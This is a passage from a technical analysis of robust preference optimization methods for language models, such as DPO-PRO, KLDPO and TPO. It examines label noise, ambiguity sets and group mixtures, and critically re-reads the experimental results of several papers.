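| Method | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
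|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

With 30% of labels reversed, DPO and Dr. DPO both had higher win rates than DPO-PRO, although the paper's text describes DPO-PRO as the best method on this measure at every noise level. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked both methods above DPO-PRO at 30%, and ranked DPO-PRO first only at 60%.

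The mathematics explains this pattern well. Reversing 30% of labels moves every probability toward 0.5, and DPO-PRO's adversary moves it further in the same direction. When 60% are reversed, the labels are wrong more often than right, so it helps to learn less from them. Every recorded probability then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move each of them to 0.5. The best policy for the resulting objective is the unchanged original model. DPO-PRO's advantage at 60% therefore isn't evidence that it can recover the true preferences.

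The batch size of 2 may also have put Dr. DPO at a disadvantage in this test. If Dr. DPO computed its weights within each batch, it could only shift weight between two records at a time.

In a second task, models wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program in India. An AI judge compared each pair of functions ten times to estimate $q$. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO 45.0%. But without added noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and DPO 55.0%. DPO-PRO's win rate rose 29 points when wrong labels were added, which is too strange to count as strong evidence of robustness, especially with only 190 prompts in the dataset.

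### How many labels are wrong?

*PORT* (2026) cites label-noise estimates of 20% to 40% for widely used datasets. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH are wrong, and removing the records they identified as mislabeled improved every training method they tested. By the $\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))$ rule, a 20% rate corresponds to a KL radius of up to 0.22 nats, and a 40% rate to one of up to 0.51 nats.

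These figures may include real disagreement as well as mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that an accurate model would give every wrong label a probability close to zero, which largely excludes pairs on which people really disagree. Among the records they removed from Anthropic HH, they found many harmful requests that a model should refuse but where both responses gave information. Annotators could reasonably have disagreed about which response was worse. In the running example without any mistakes, 8.9% of labels go against the majority on their pair, and a method that treats all dissent as error would count all of them as mistakes.

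The estimate also depends on the method's settings. In a test on movie reviews with 40% of labels wrong, Hölder-DPO estimated 24% with its default setting and 25% to 44% with others. It was more accurate on a cleaned version of Anthropic HH. Its 25% estimate for the original HH dataset could therefore be too high because it includes disagreement, or too low because the method misses some errors.

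### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes label noise to mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators. Some of these cause random errors, while others push labels in a consistent direction. For example, an AI judge that favors long responses makes the same kind of error on many pairs.

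Systematic errors can put the clean preferences outside a KL ball even if the total number of errors stays the same. In each row below, people would agree about every pair, and 20% of all labels are wrong:

| Where the errors are | KL to the clean preferences, in nats |
|---|---|
| 20% of labels on every pair | 0.22 |
| 50% of labels on 40% of pairs | 0.28 |
| 80% of labels on 25% of pairs | 0.40 |
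| All labels on 20% of pairs | Infinite |

In the last row, the correct labels never appear on the affected pairs. DPO-PRO can't help there either, because annotators who all make the same mistake look unanimous. The Wasserstein distance is the same in every row.

Methods that give more weight to examples with low losses can do worse than ordinary training when label errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a test on Anthropic HH with label errors that favored shorter responses. Once at least 20% of labels were wrong, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below DPO's. This is likely because the policy can quickly learn a simple rule such as "shorter is better". The wrong labels would then have low losses, so Dr. DPO would give them more weight and give less to correct labels that contradict the rule.

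Real disagreement can look exactly like random error, so correcting for error can remove a minority's preferences. On contested pairs in the running example, rDPO with an assumed error rate of 10% would turn the recorded share of 0.82 into 0.90, which is the share among the majority alone.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or a tie, and estimates how likely each is from the policy's margin. This could stop the policy from learning a strong preference where people have none. But the margin can't distinguish a pair that nobody cares about from one on which people hold strong, opposing preferences when both have a preference share of 0.5.

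A ball defined on preference records can't distinguish these cases, for the same reason it can't distinguish drift from a changed population. Developers need other information to tell them apart. Asking the same person again can reveal random mistakes, and comparing an AI judge with people can reveal a consistent bias.

If we know who gave each label, we can also distinguish carelessness from disagreement. In the running example, a minority member chooses B on 90% of contested pairs and 5% of other pairs. A majority member who makes random mistakes 20% of the time chooses B on 26% of contested pairs and 23% of other pairs. A few dozen labels per person would usually be enough to tell these two kinds of annotator apart.

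## If the ball contains the real shift, does training on it protect the model?

A KL ball of moderate radius can contain several kinds of real shift. If the deployment distribution $Q^*$ lies in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, then every policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[\ell_\theta] \;\le\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the policy's loss on a record. So in a formal sense the answer is yes. Robust training minimizes the right-hand side, which is an upper limit on the deployment loss. But a lower limit doesn't imply a lower loss. The deployment loss can stay where it was or even rise, provided it remains under the limit. How much the training helps depends on how closely the worst distribution in the ball resembles the real shift.

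### The adversary's choice in the running example

Ordinary DPO fits the training distribution in the running example exactly, giving A a probability of 0.82 on contested pairs and 0.95 on the others. Its loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded label. The smallest KL ball that contains the real shift has a radius of 0.079 nats, which corresponds to a temperature $\tau$ of 2.19. Multiplying each training weight by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and dividing by the sum, 1.206, gives the adversary's weights:

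| Type of record | Loss | Multiplier | Training weight | Adversary's weight | Weight after the real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pair, A preferred | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.150 |
| Contested pair, B preferred | 1.71 | 2.19 | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| Other pair, A preferred | 0.05 | 1.02 | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.665 |
| Other pair, B preferred | 3.00 | 3.93 | 0.035 | 0.114 | 0.035 |

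The adversary raises the weight of dissenting labels on uncontested pairs from 3.5% to 11.4%, because the policy assigns these labels the lowest probability. It raises the weight of dissenting labels on contested pairs less, from 5.4% to 9.8%. The real shift leaves the weight on uncontested pairs unchanged and raises the weight on contested pairs to 15%. The average loss is 0.28 in training, 0.43 after the real shift and 0.58 under the adversary's weights, so the bound overstates the increase in loss by a factor of about two.

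### What the robust policy gains

So far the policy was fixed. In robust training it also responds to the adversary, and the process settles when the policy fits the reweighted distribution. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators chose A on some pair and the policy's margin in favor of A is $m$. The loss on a label for B exceeds the loss on a label for A by exactly $m$, so the adversary's weights multiply the odds of A by $e^{-m/\tau}$. The policy fits the new odds when

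$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{m}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\tau}{\tau+1}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Robust training over a KL ball therefore shrinks every margin by the same factor, whether or not the pair is contested. The table shows the resulting policies in the running example.

| Radius in nats | Factor on every margin | Probability of A, contested pairs | Probability of A, other pairs | Training loss | Deployment loss | Worst-case loss |
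|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.426 | 0.280 |
| 0.023 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.299 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| 0.079 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.337 | 0.417 | 0.506 |
| 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.688 |

With a radius of 0.079, robust training lowers the deployment loss from 0.426 to 0.417. The best possible policy for the deployment population would have a loss of 0.347, so this is about a tenth of the possible improvement. The loss falls from 0.96 to 0.78 on contested pairs but rises from 0.20 to 0.26 on the other pairs, which are more than twice as common.

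The best radius for this shift is about 0.02, which is too small to contain it. Above a radius of about 0.10, the robust policy does worse in deployment than ordinary DPO. Training with the safe radius of 0.51, which comes from the change in group shares, produces a policy with almost no preferences.

A Wasserstein ball does worse here. The adversary reverses 9.6% of the labels, starting with the pairs that have the largest margins. The robust policy lowers those margins until all the margins are equal, which gives A a probability of 0.815 on every pair. Its worst-case loss is 0.48, compared with 0.56 for ordinary DPO. Because the margins are equal, reversing any 9.6% of the labels from A to B produces the same loss of 0.48, so the bound is exact for the real shift. But ordinary DPO has a loss of only 0.43 on the real shift, so training on a ball that contains this shift made the policy worse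 at handling it.

These calculations assume that the policy can fit each kind of pair separately and that the training distribution is known. Their results also depend on which shift occurs. If dissent grew mainly on the pairs with the largest margins, as in deliberate sabotage, the adversary's choice would be much closer to the real shift and the robust policy would gain more.

### Why the same response keeps winning

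The factor $\tau/(\tau+1)$ is always positive, so a KL ball can weaken a preference but never reverse it. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved three theorems about this behavior for classifiers in general in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* The theorems cover balls defined by f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities and include KL and chi-squared.

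Their first theorem concerns the error rate, where every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0. The adversary does the most damage by raising the weight of all the wrong answers equally, so the worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error. In a KL ball of radius 0.079, a model with 10% errors has a worst-case error of 24%, and one with 12% errors has 27%. The model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, except that the two tie when both worst cases reach 100%. A developer who picks hyperparameters by worst-case accuracy over the ball will therefore pick the ones with the best ordinary accuracy.

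The second theorem covers the losses developers train with, including the logistic loss. It assumes that the model can represent any function and that the training distribution is known exactly. Under these conditions, robust training has a solution that predicts the most common training label for every input, just as ordinary training does.

Hu and colleagues don't discuss preference optimization, so applying the theorem to DPO is an inference. The inference seems safe because DPO's loss is the logistic loss of the margin. In the ideal case, then, robust DPO ranks the response that most training annotators preferred first, even if the ball contains a population whose majority prefers the other response. Suppose the minority in the running example grew to 60% of users. Only 42% of people would then choose A on contested pairs, and a KL ball of radius 0.12 would contain that distribution.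 The robust policy would still rank A first, unless the radius were too large for the policy to favor either response.

A tie is always closer to the training distribution than a reversal is. When the adversary has brought a pair to an even split, the best margin is zero and both labels have the same loss. The adversary cannot raise the loss by shifting the split further toward B, so the policy never trains on a majority for B.

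This has three limits. Real networks can't fit every pair separately, so changing the weights on some records can change the ranking on others. Developers also have only a finite dataset, not the true distribution. Finally, a language model generates text as well as ranking responses, and the margins determine how strongly it favors one kind of text, so a policy with the same rankings but smaller margins will write differently.

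If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying every margin by $\tau/(\tau+1)$ gives the same policy as ordinary DPO with its strength $\beta$ multiplied by $(\tau+1)/\tau$. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.1$, the multiplier is 11. In this ideal case, robust training over a KL ball only keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which a developer could also do by choosing a larger $\beta$. To show that the robust method does more than this, an experiment would need to compare it with ordinary DPO at several values of $\beta$.

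The third theorem applies to any model, including a neural network, and to a finite dataset. It proves that wherever robust training settles, ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle too. A steeper loss is one that reacts more strongly to records with high losses. For DPO with a KL ball, multiplying the gradient on each record by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and integrating gives the steeper loss

$$\tau\,(1+e^{-m})^{1/\tau}.$$

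At a temperature of 1 this is the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, plus a constant. Under ordinary DPO, a record whose label the policy strongly contradicts, with a margin of −5, has about twice as much influence on the update as a record with a margin of 0. Under the exponential loss it has 148 times as much. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes the model sensitive to outliers without making its predictions robust. They are more positive about problems such as regression, where the training loss is also the measure of success. DPO falls somewhere in between, since both the rankings and the margins matter.

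Their experiments come close to testing directly whether containing the shift is enough. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL ball of radius 0.5, then measured the error under the worst change in class or subcategory proportions that had a KL divergence of at most 0.5. Every shift in the test was therefore inside the ball, at the level of the underlying distributions. Training on the ball still gave a higher error than ordinary training in nine of twelve comparisons, a lower error in two and the same error in one. On satellite images with changed class proportions, the error was 47.9% with the ball and 39.5% with ordinary training. Training that reweighted whole classes or subcategories had a lower error than training on the ball in all twelve comparisons.

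When Hu and colleagues measured the training loss instead of the error rate, each method did best on the objective it had optimized. Training on the ball therefore lowered the worst-case loss over the ball, as intended, but didn't improve predictions under the tested shifts.

### What the WDPO and KLDPO experiments tested

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of WDPO and KLDPO approach those of the best robust policy as the amount of data grows. The distance shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many records instead of four. They suspect a better analysis could improve the robust rate. The theorem doesn't show whether the best robust policy suits a particular deployment population, so evidence for that has to come from experiments, and they ran three kinds.

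In Xu and colleagues' simplest experiment, a small GPT-2 classifier scored texts for anger and fear, and a weighted mixture of the two scores determined which of two responses was preferred. They tested both a weighted average and a geometric version. The training labels put 10% of the weight on anger and 90% on fear, and the evaluation gradually moved the weight toward anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse as the mixture changed, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and eventually outperformed it.

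This shift could plausibly lie in a moderate KL ball. The classifier's scores are between 0 and 1, so if the labels use them without rescaling, no response wins more than 73% of the time. With the weighted average, even if one response in every pair were all anger and the other all fear, the shift from the training mixture to pure anger would have a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. With less extreme responses, it would be much smaller. But the main results include neither the shift's actual KL divergence nor the radius implied by the temperature. A simpler explanation for the stable scores could be that the policy learned only a weak preference for fear. Such a policy would stay close to its starting model, and its score would depend less on which emotion the evaluation rewards.

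The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores text on 19 separate objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained 1B-parameter Llama models on labels from three pairs of objectives, weighting the two objectives in each pair equally. They scored the models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for all three pairs.

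To tell whether a ball contains this shift, we would need to know how often the training and evaluation objectives favor different responses, and the main results don't include that number. The gains also seem to come partly from something other than protection against a shift. One set of training labels came from the average of correctness and helpfulness, and both were also evaluation measures. A model that beats DPO on each of them also beats it on their average, which is the training objective itself. In that case, the robust methods did better even without a shift. They may have prevented overfitting, or kept the policy from moving too far from the reference model.

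The third experiment trained models on ArmoRM's overall preferences and tested them on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. These are the results for the 8B-parameter Llama model:

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, temperature 0.005 | KLDPO, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
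| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

KLDPO gained 10 to 13 points on IFEval and about 20 on MATH, but lost 8 to 10 on MUSR. The 3B model also improved on IFEval, from 0.55 to 0.74 with KLDPO and to 0.62 with WDPO. With the 1B model, the differences were smaller, and DPO was slightly ahead on GPQA.

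It makes little sense to ask whether this shift lay in the ball, because the ball contains distributions of preference records, while these benchmarks contain questions with correct answers and instructions that a program can check. The benchmarks measure whether preference training damages or improves a model's general abilities, which matters to a developer but isn't a preference shift. DPO's score of 0.03 on MATH suggests that it damaged them considerably. The comparison doesn't include the model before preference training, so KLDPO may have added ability or only preserved what was there. By the formula above, a temperature of 0.005 would ideally be equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by 201, which would leave the model almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues varied how long DPO trained for the 1B model, but the leaderboard comparison has no DPO run with a larger $\beta$.

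These experiments provide some evidence that WDPO and KLDPO are useful training methods, but very little about the balls, because none of them shows that the test shift was inside one.

### Evidence from measured shifts in tabular data

Researchers have measured real distribution shifts much more thoroughly in tabular data (rows with fixed columns, such as age, occupation and income) than in preference data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu et al., 2023) studied natural shifts between places and times. Its latest revision (August 2025) covers 8 datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, with 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how hyperparameters were chosen affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

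The most common shift was a change in the labels for given inputs, the equivalent of a conditional preference shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of the work by Liu, Wang and colleagues, separates this from a change in the inputs by comparing a model's performance in two places on inputs common to both. Any drop on those inputs must come from the labels. In 87% of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, changed labels accounted for over half the drop. For example, an income model trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and changed labels explained 89% of the loss.

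*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) comes closer to the question of whether the ball contains the real shift. Kim, Jo and Chae adapted TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, by training 0.016% of its parameters. They divided people in five datasets into groups by an attribute and the correct label, such as women with high incomes, and measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest. One version of their method trained over a chi-squared ball around the data, without any group information.

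By the earlier chi-squared rule, a radius of $1/g-1$ covers any group with a share $g$ of the data. Kim and colleagues define the divergence as half as large, so a ball of radius $\rho$ contains every group whose share is at least $1/(2\rho+1)$:

| Radius | Smallest group certain to be in the ball | Accuracy on the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | 47.3% |
| 0.44 | 53% of the data | 47.2% |
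| 2.25 | 18% | 37.8% |
| 16 | 3% | 37.2% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 37.1% |

As the ball grew to include smaller groups, accuracy on the worst-off group fell by 10 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to high-loss records may not be enough. When they instead estimated groups from the data and trained for the worst one, accuracy was 72.6%.

Balls did less badly in the same paper's other results. For ordinary neural networks on these datasets, accuracy on the worst-off group was 44.7% without a ball, 43.2% with a KL ball and 47.8% with a chi-squared ball, compared with 71.8% when training used the true groups. The effect of a ball thus seems to vary with the model and the tuning, but no ball helped nearly as much as information about the groups.

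These findings probably carry over to preferences in part. Liu and colleagues attribute the changed labels to missing variables, such as local economic conditions. They expect fewer such changes in language tasks, because a text usually contains most of the information needed to predict the label. That is convincing for a task like deciding whether a review is positive. But a preference also depends on who is judging, which standard preference records don't include, so in this respect preference data are more like a census table than like most language tasks.

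Other differences weaken the comparison. Most of the tabular studies measured accuracy or a similar score, and Hu and colleagues' first theorem implies that a ball should do little for accuracy. A robust method could still improve the text a policy writes. Tabular models also don't produce their own inputs, whereas a language model's responses change as it trains. Changed labels may be a smaller part of the problem in deployment, since prompts also vary greatly between users and places.

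The tabular studies also suggest collecting a few labels from the new population instead of guessing a radius. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 22 algorithms, five of them robust, on 7,650 shifts between US states. They converted each row to text, computed its embedding with a language model and trained a small network on the embeddings. They then fine-tuned the network on 32 labeled examples from the new state. In one task, predicting who has public health insurance, fine-tuning raised the average score by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs of states with the largest label changes, but by only 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. The robust methods also used labels from the new state, because Zeng and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters with another 32 labeled examples.

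A similarly small sample could reveal the shift in the running example. If half of the new users prefer A on contested pairs, 32 labels on such pairs would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.09, which is easily small enough to rule out the old share of 0.82. If the developer doesn't know which pairs are contested and samples at random, only about 10 of the 32 labels would be on contested pairs, so the standard error would rise to 0.16 and the evidence of a shift would be much weaker.

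## Which structured sets can represent what the balls miss?

A ball lets the adversary change each record separately, so the worst distribution usually adds dissent on pairs where people agree. A structured set requires related records to change together. For example, if only the proportions of annotator groups may change, the adversary can't add weight to a minority member's odd choices without adding the same weight to everything else the minority chose.

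### Mixtures of known groups

Suppose the developer in the running example knows which group each annotator belongs to. If $P_1$ is the distribution of the majority's records and $P_2$ that of the minority's, the set of all mixtures is

$$\{(1-w)\,P_1 + w\,P_2 \;:\; 0 \le w \le 1\}.$$

On contested pairs, the share choosing A is $0.9 - 0.8w$. It falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as $w$ grows and equals 0.50 at $w = 0.5$. On uncontested pairs, the share is always 0.95. The set therefore contains the deployment population and excludes every distribution that reverses labels on uncontested pairs.

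A developer can also cap the minority's share $w$. As long as the policy favors A on contested pairs, the adversary chooses the largest share allowed, and the policy fits that mixture. The table compares the results with the smallest KL ball that contains the real shift, for a policy that can't see who is asking:

| Ambiguity set | Probability of A, contested pairs | Probability of A, other pairs | Training loss | Deployment loss |
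|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.426 |
| KL ball, radius 0.079 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.337 | 0.417 |
| Minority share up to 30% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.299 | 0.363 |
| All mixtures | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.347 | 0.347 |

Even the set capped at 30%, which doesn't contain the deployment population, gives a much lower deployment loss than the KL ball that does. Training on all mixtures gives the lowest deployment loss that a single policy can reach. This is partly luck, because the two groups mirror each other and the worst mixture happens to be the deployment population. Training on all mixtures does worse than ordinary DPO if the population doesn't change, and does better only if the minority's share rises above 28%.

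Hu and colleagues proposed this kind of set for classification, with a limit on how far the group proportions may move. For a chi-squared limit of moderate radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$\bar R + \sqrt{\rho}\;\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g-\bar R)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the training share of group $g$, $R_g$ its average loss and $\bar R$ the overall average. The second term measures how unevenly the model serves the groups. In the running example, ordinary DPO has a loss of 0.24 on the majority's records and 0.61 on the minority's. At a radius of 1.78, the smallest that allows a 50% minority, the formula gives 0.43. That is exactly the loss after the real shift, whereas the worst case over the KL ball was 0.58.

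In their experiments, reweighting whole classes or subcategories lowered the worst-case error in 11 of 12 comparisons with ordinary training and left it about the same in the other. But it raised the ordinary error in 11 of the 12. On census data, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1% and the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. On images of letters grouped by subcategory, the ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

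### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the set of all mixtures to preference training. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is also that of an unrelated reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization.) The algorithm keeps a weight $\alpha_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a record at random from the whole dataset and note its group $g$. Larger groups come up more often.
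2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\ell$ is the policy's loss on the record, $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of records and $N_g$ the number from group $g$.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the record, with the gradient multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups appearing less often. Each loss multiplies the existing weight, so the weights depend on all the losses so far, and a group whose loss stays higher than the others' gains more and more influence.

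The method also writes the group into the prompt, as a number or a description, which matters more than the weights do in the running example. With the group in the prompt, the policy can choose A with probability 0.9 for majority members and 0.1 for minority members. Its loss is then 0.24 whatever the proportions are, lower than any entry in the table above. Ordinary DPO with the same prompts would learn the same policy, since fitting each group separately minimizes every group's loss at once. Ramesh and colleagues prove a similar result for reward maximization, showing that when the group is in the prompt and there is no limit on what the policy can represent, the best policy for the worst-off group is also the best one on average.

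The group weights are therefore useful mainly when some groups have little data or are harder to learn, so training can't fit all groups equally well. If users don't reveal their group, the single-policy limit applies again.

The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains 2,554 survey questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues took records from Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country. The country's most popular answer counted as preferred, and a randomly chosen alternative as rejected. They fine-tuned the 2B-parameter Gemma model on the popular answers, then compared ordinary and group-robust training over five random seeds. Both versions used identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared distance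 from a fixed target margin.

Group-robust training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed its gap with the best-served one. The algorithm moved weight to the two countries where the model was initially worst at ranking answers. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most records, so the algorithm apparently weighted countries by difficulty rather than size.

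This is reasonable evidence that group weights can help a model that knows whom it is answering for, but weaker evidence about a changed population. The records contain only each country's most popular answer, so a question that splits a country 51 to 49 looks the same as one that everyone answers alike. The test data are also small. A tenth of China's records is about 31 questions, so the accuracy for China in a single run could easily be off by several points.

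Simulations in the same paper suggest first trying a simpler method, which weights each record in inverse proportion to its group's size. When two groups differed only in size, this worked almost as well as the robust method, and in one setting exactly as well. The robust method had a clearer advantage in worst-group loss when one group's preferences were harder to learn. But in some of those settings, robust IPO overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

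### TPO's separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

A group set assumes that each group stays the same inside. TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, relaxes this by giving each source of change its own limit:

- Group proportions may move up to a fixed total variation distance from the training proportions.
- Within each group, prompts may move a limited distance in embedding space.
- For each pair, up to a share $r$ of the recorded label may reverse.

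The response pairs stay fixed, so the set contains no new responses. The limits apply separately, so using up one doesn't leave less room for the others. A developer who expects many changed labels and few changed prompts can set those limits directly, instead of choosing a weight that converts one kind of change into the other. But the adversary can reach all three limits at once.

For a pair of responses, the label part gives the same loss as the robust method of Wu, Qian and colleagues: the ordinary DPO loss plus $r\,\max(0,m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favor of the recorded choice. For positive margins the slope is $r - 1/(1+e^{m})$, which is zero at

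$$m = \ln\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

When $r = 0.1$, the best margin is 2.20, which gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.90. When $r$ is 0.5 or more, the best margin is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the label.

If the policy gives many similar pairs the same margin, the label part multiplies A's probability by $1-r$, but doesn't lower it below one half. With $r = 0.1$, the running example's policy would choose A with probability 0.74 on contested pairs and 0.86 on uncontested pairs, for a deployment loss of 0.418, which is barely better than ordinary DPO. The set needs $r = 0.39$ to contain the real shift, and at that radius A's probability on uncontested pairs drops to 0.58 and the deployment loss rises to 0.60.

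But TPO allows a different radius $r$ for each group of records. If the contested pairs formed their own group, a radius of 0.39 for that group and zero for the rest would reach the best possible loss, 0.347. The benefit comes entirely from knowing which pairs are contested.

The training algorithm first moves each prompt's token vectors slightly in the direction that raises the loss, usually with a single gradient step. It then updates the group weights as GRPO does, pulls them back within their radius, and updates the policy. Jian and Yang also cap how far any one prompt can move. A true Wasserstein ball would let a few prompts move a long way, so the cap excludes distributions that contain a distant new topic. They acknowledge that movements in embedding space may not capture every kind of change in real prompts.

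### TPO's experiments

The main tests used short social media texts expressing five emotions. The prompts were the first four tokens of each text, and small models wrote eight completions. A reward model that scored anger and fear decided which completion was preferred, with 20% of the weight on anger in training. Jian and Yang then changed one thing at a time:

- For the group shift, they sorted the records into six clusters by their embeddings. The clusters made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data and equal shares of the test data.
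- For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym.
- For the preference shift, they raised the weight on anger to 80%.

A fourth test combined all three. The table shows how often the 0.5B-parameter Qwen model ranked the preferred response higher in the cluster where it did worst, averaged over three seeds:

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
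|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.4% | 77.1% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| WDPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| TPO, group part only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| TPO, prompt part only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| TPO, label part only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Full TPO | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

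Full TPO did well throughout, but the group part barely helped under the group shift. Its 0.6-point advantage over DPO is smaller than the spread between seeds, which was 0.9 points for DPO and 1.4 for the group part. WDPO, which doesn't use the groups, did better than the group part. On the 1B-parameter Llama model, however, WDPO scored 80.9% under the group shift, while DPO and the group part both scored 83.4% and full TPO scored 83.5%.

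The test behind this poor result was unfavorable to group sets. The equal proportions used in the test were at a total variation distance of 0.32 from the training proportions, but the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the group set never contained the test proportions. They also chose the radius by average accuracy on validation data with the training proportions, which gives no reason to prefer a large radius. The groups were clusters of similar text whose preferences all came from the same reward formula, so the test didn't include groups of people who disagree.

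The prompt part was the best of the three in every column, including the preference shift, which the label part was designed for. It also beat DPO by six points when there was no shift. So its benefit probably comes from making the policy smoother in general, as with WDPO, rather than from matching the ambiguity set to the shift.

Tests on larger models gave similar results. Averaged over the four shifts, TPO raised worst-cluster accuracy by 3.3 points on a 3B Qwen model (4.7 on the smaller version) and by 4.7 points on a 3B Llama model (0.5 on the smaller version). On the 3B Llama model, TPO also raised average accuracy by 5.3 points when there was no shift. Jian and Yang note that, within each model family, TPO raised average accuracy more where DPO had done worse.

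They tested the label part separately by reversing 10% to 40% of the training labels for the 1B Llama model. When the reversed labels were random, rDPO did best, as expected, because it corrects for exactly this error. TPO generally did better than DPO and about as well as Dr. DPO. A penalty on large margins is best suited to a different shift, in which an attacker reverses the labels with the largest margins. In that test, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates, but TPO beat every other method at higher rates.

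Finally, Jian and Yang trained on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's categories as groups, and evaluated the models on the six-benchmark leaderboard that Xu and colleagues had used. TPO's clearest gain was in following instructions. On the 8B Llama model, its IFEval score rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.6, while most other scores changed by about a point or less. On the 1B model, Dr. DPO had a slightly higher average than TPO (28.95 against 28.77).

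The DPO baseline is more informative. On the 8B Llama model, Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO scored 75.4 out of 100 on IFEval and 19.5 on MATH, far above Xu and colleagues' DPO run and close to KLDPO's results. Jian and Yang used a DPO strength $\beta$ of 0.1, while Xu and colleagues used 0.01. The two experiments may differ in other settings and in how they score answers, but the comparison still supports the suspicion that much of KLDPO's gain came from staying closer to the reference model.

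### Missing, mistaken and small groups

No mixture of known groups can represent a group whose preferences lie outside their range. If only the majority had labeled the data in the running example, the group set would contain a single distribution, and training on it would be ordinary DPO. A KL ball does better because it can give more weight to the 10% of majority labels that favor B. A developer who suspects that a group is missing could combine a group set with a small ball, or recruit annotators from that group.

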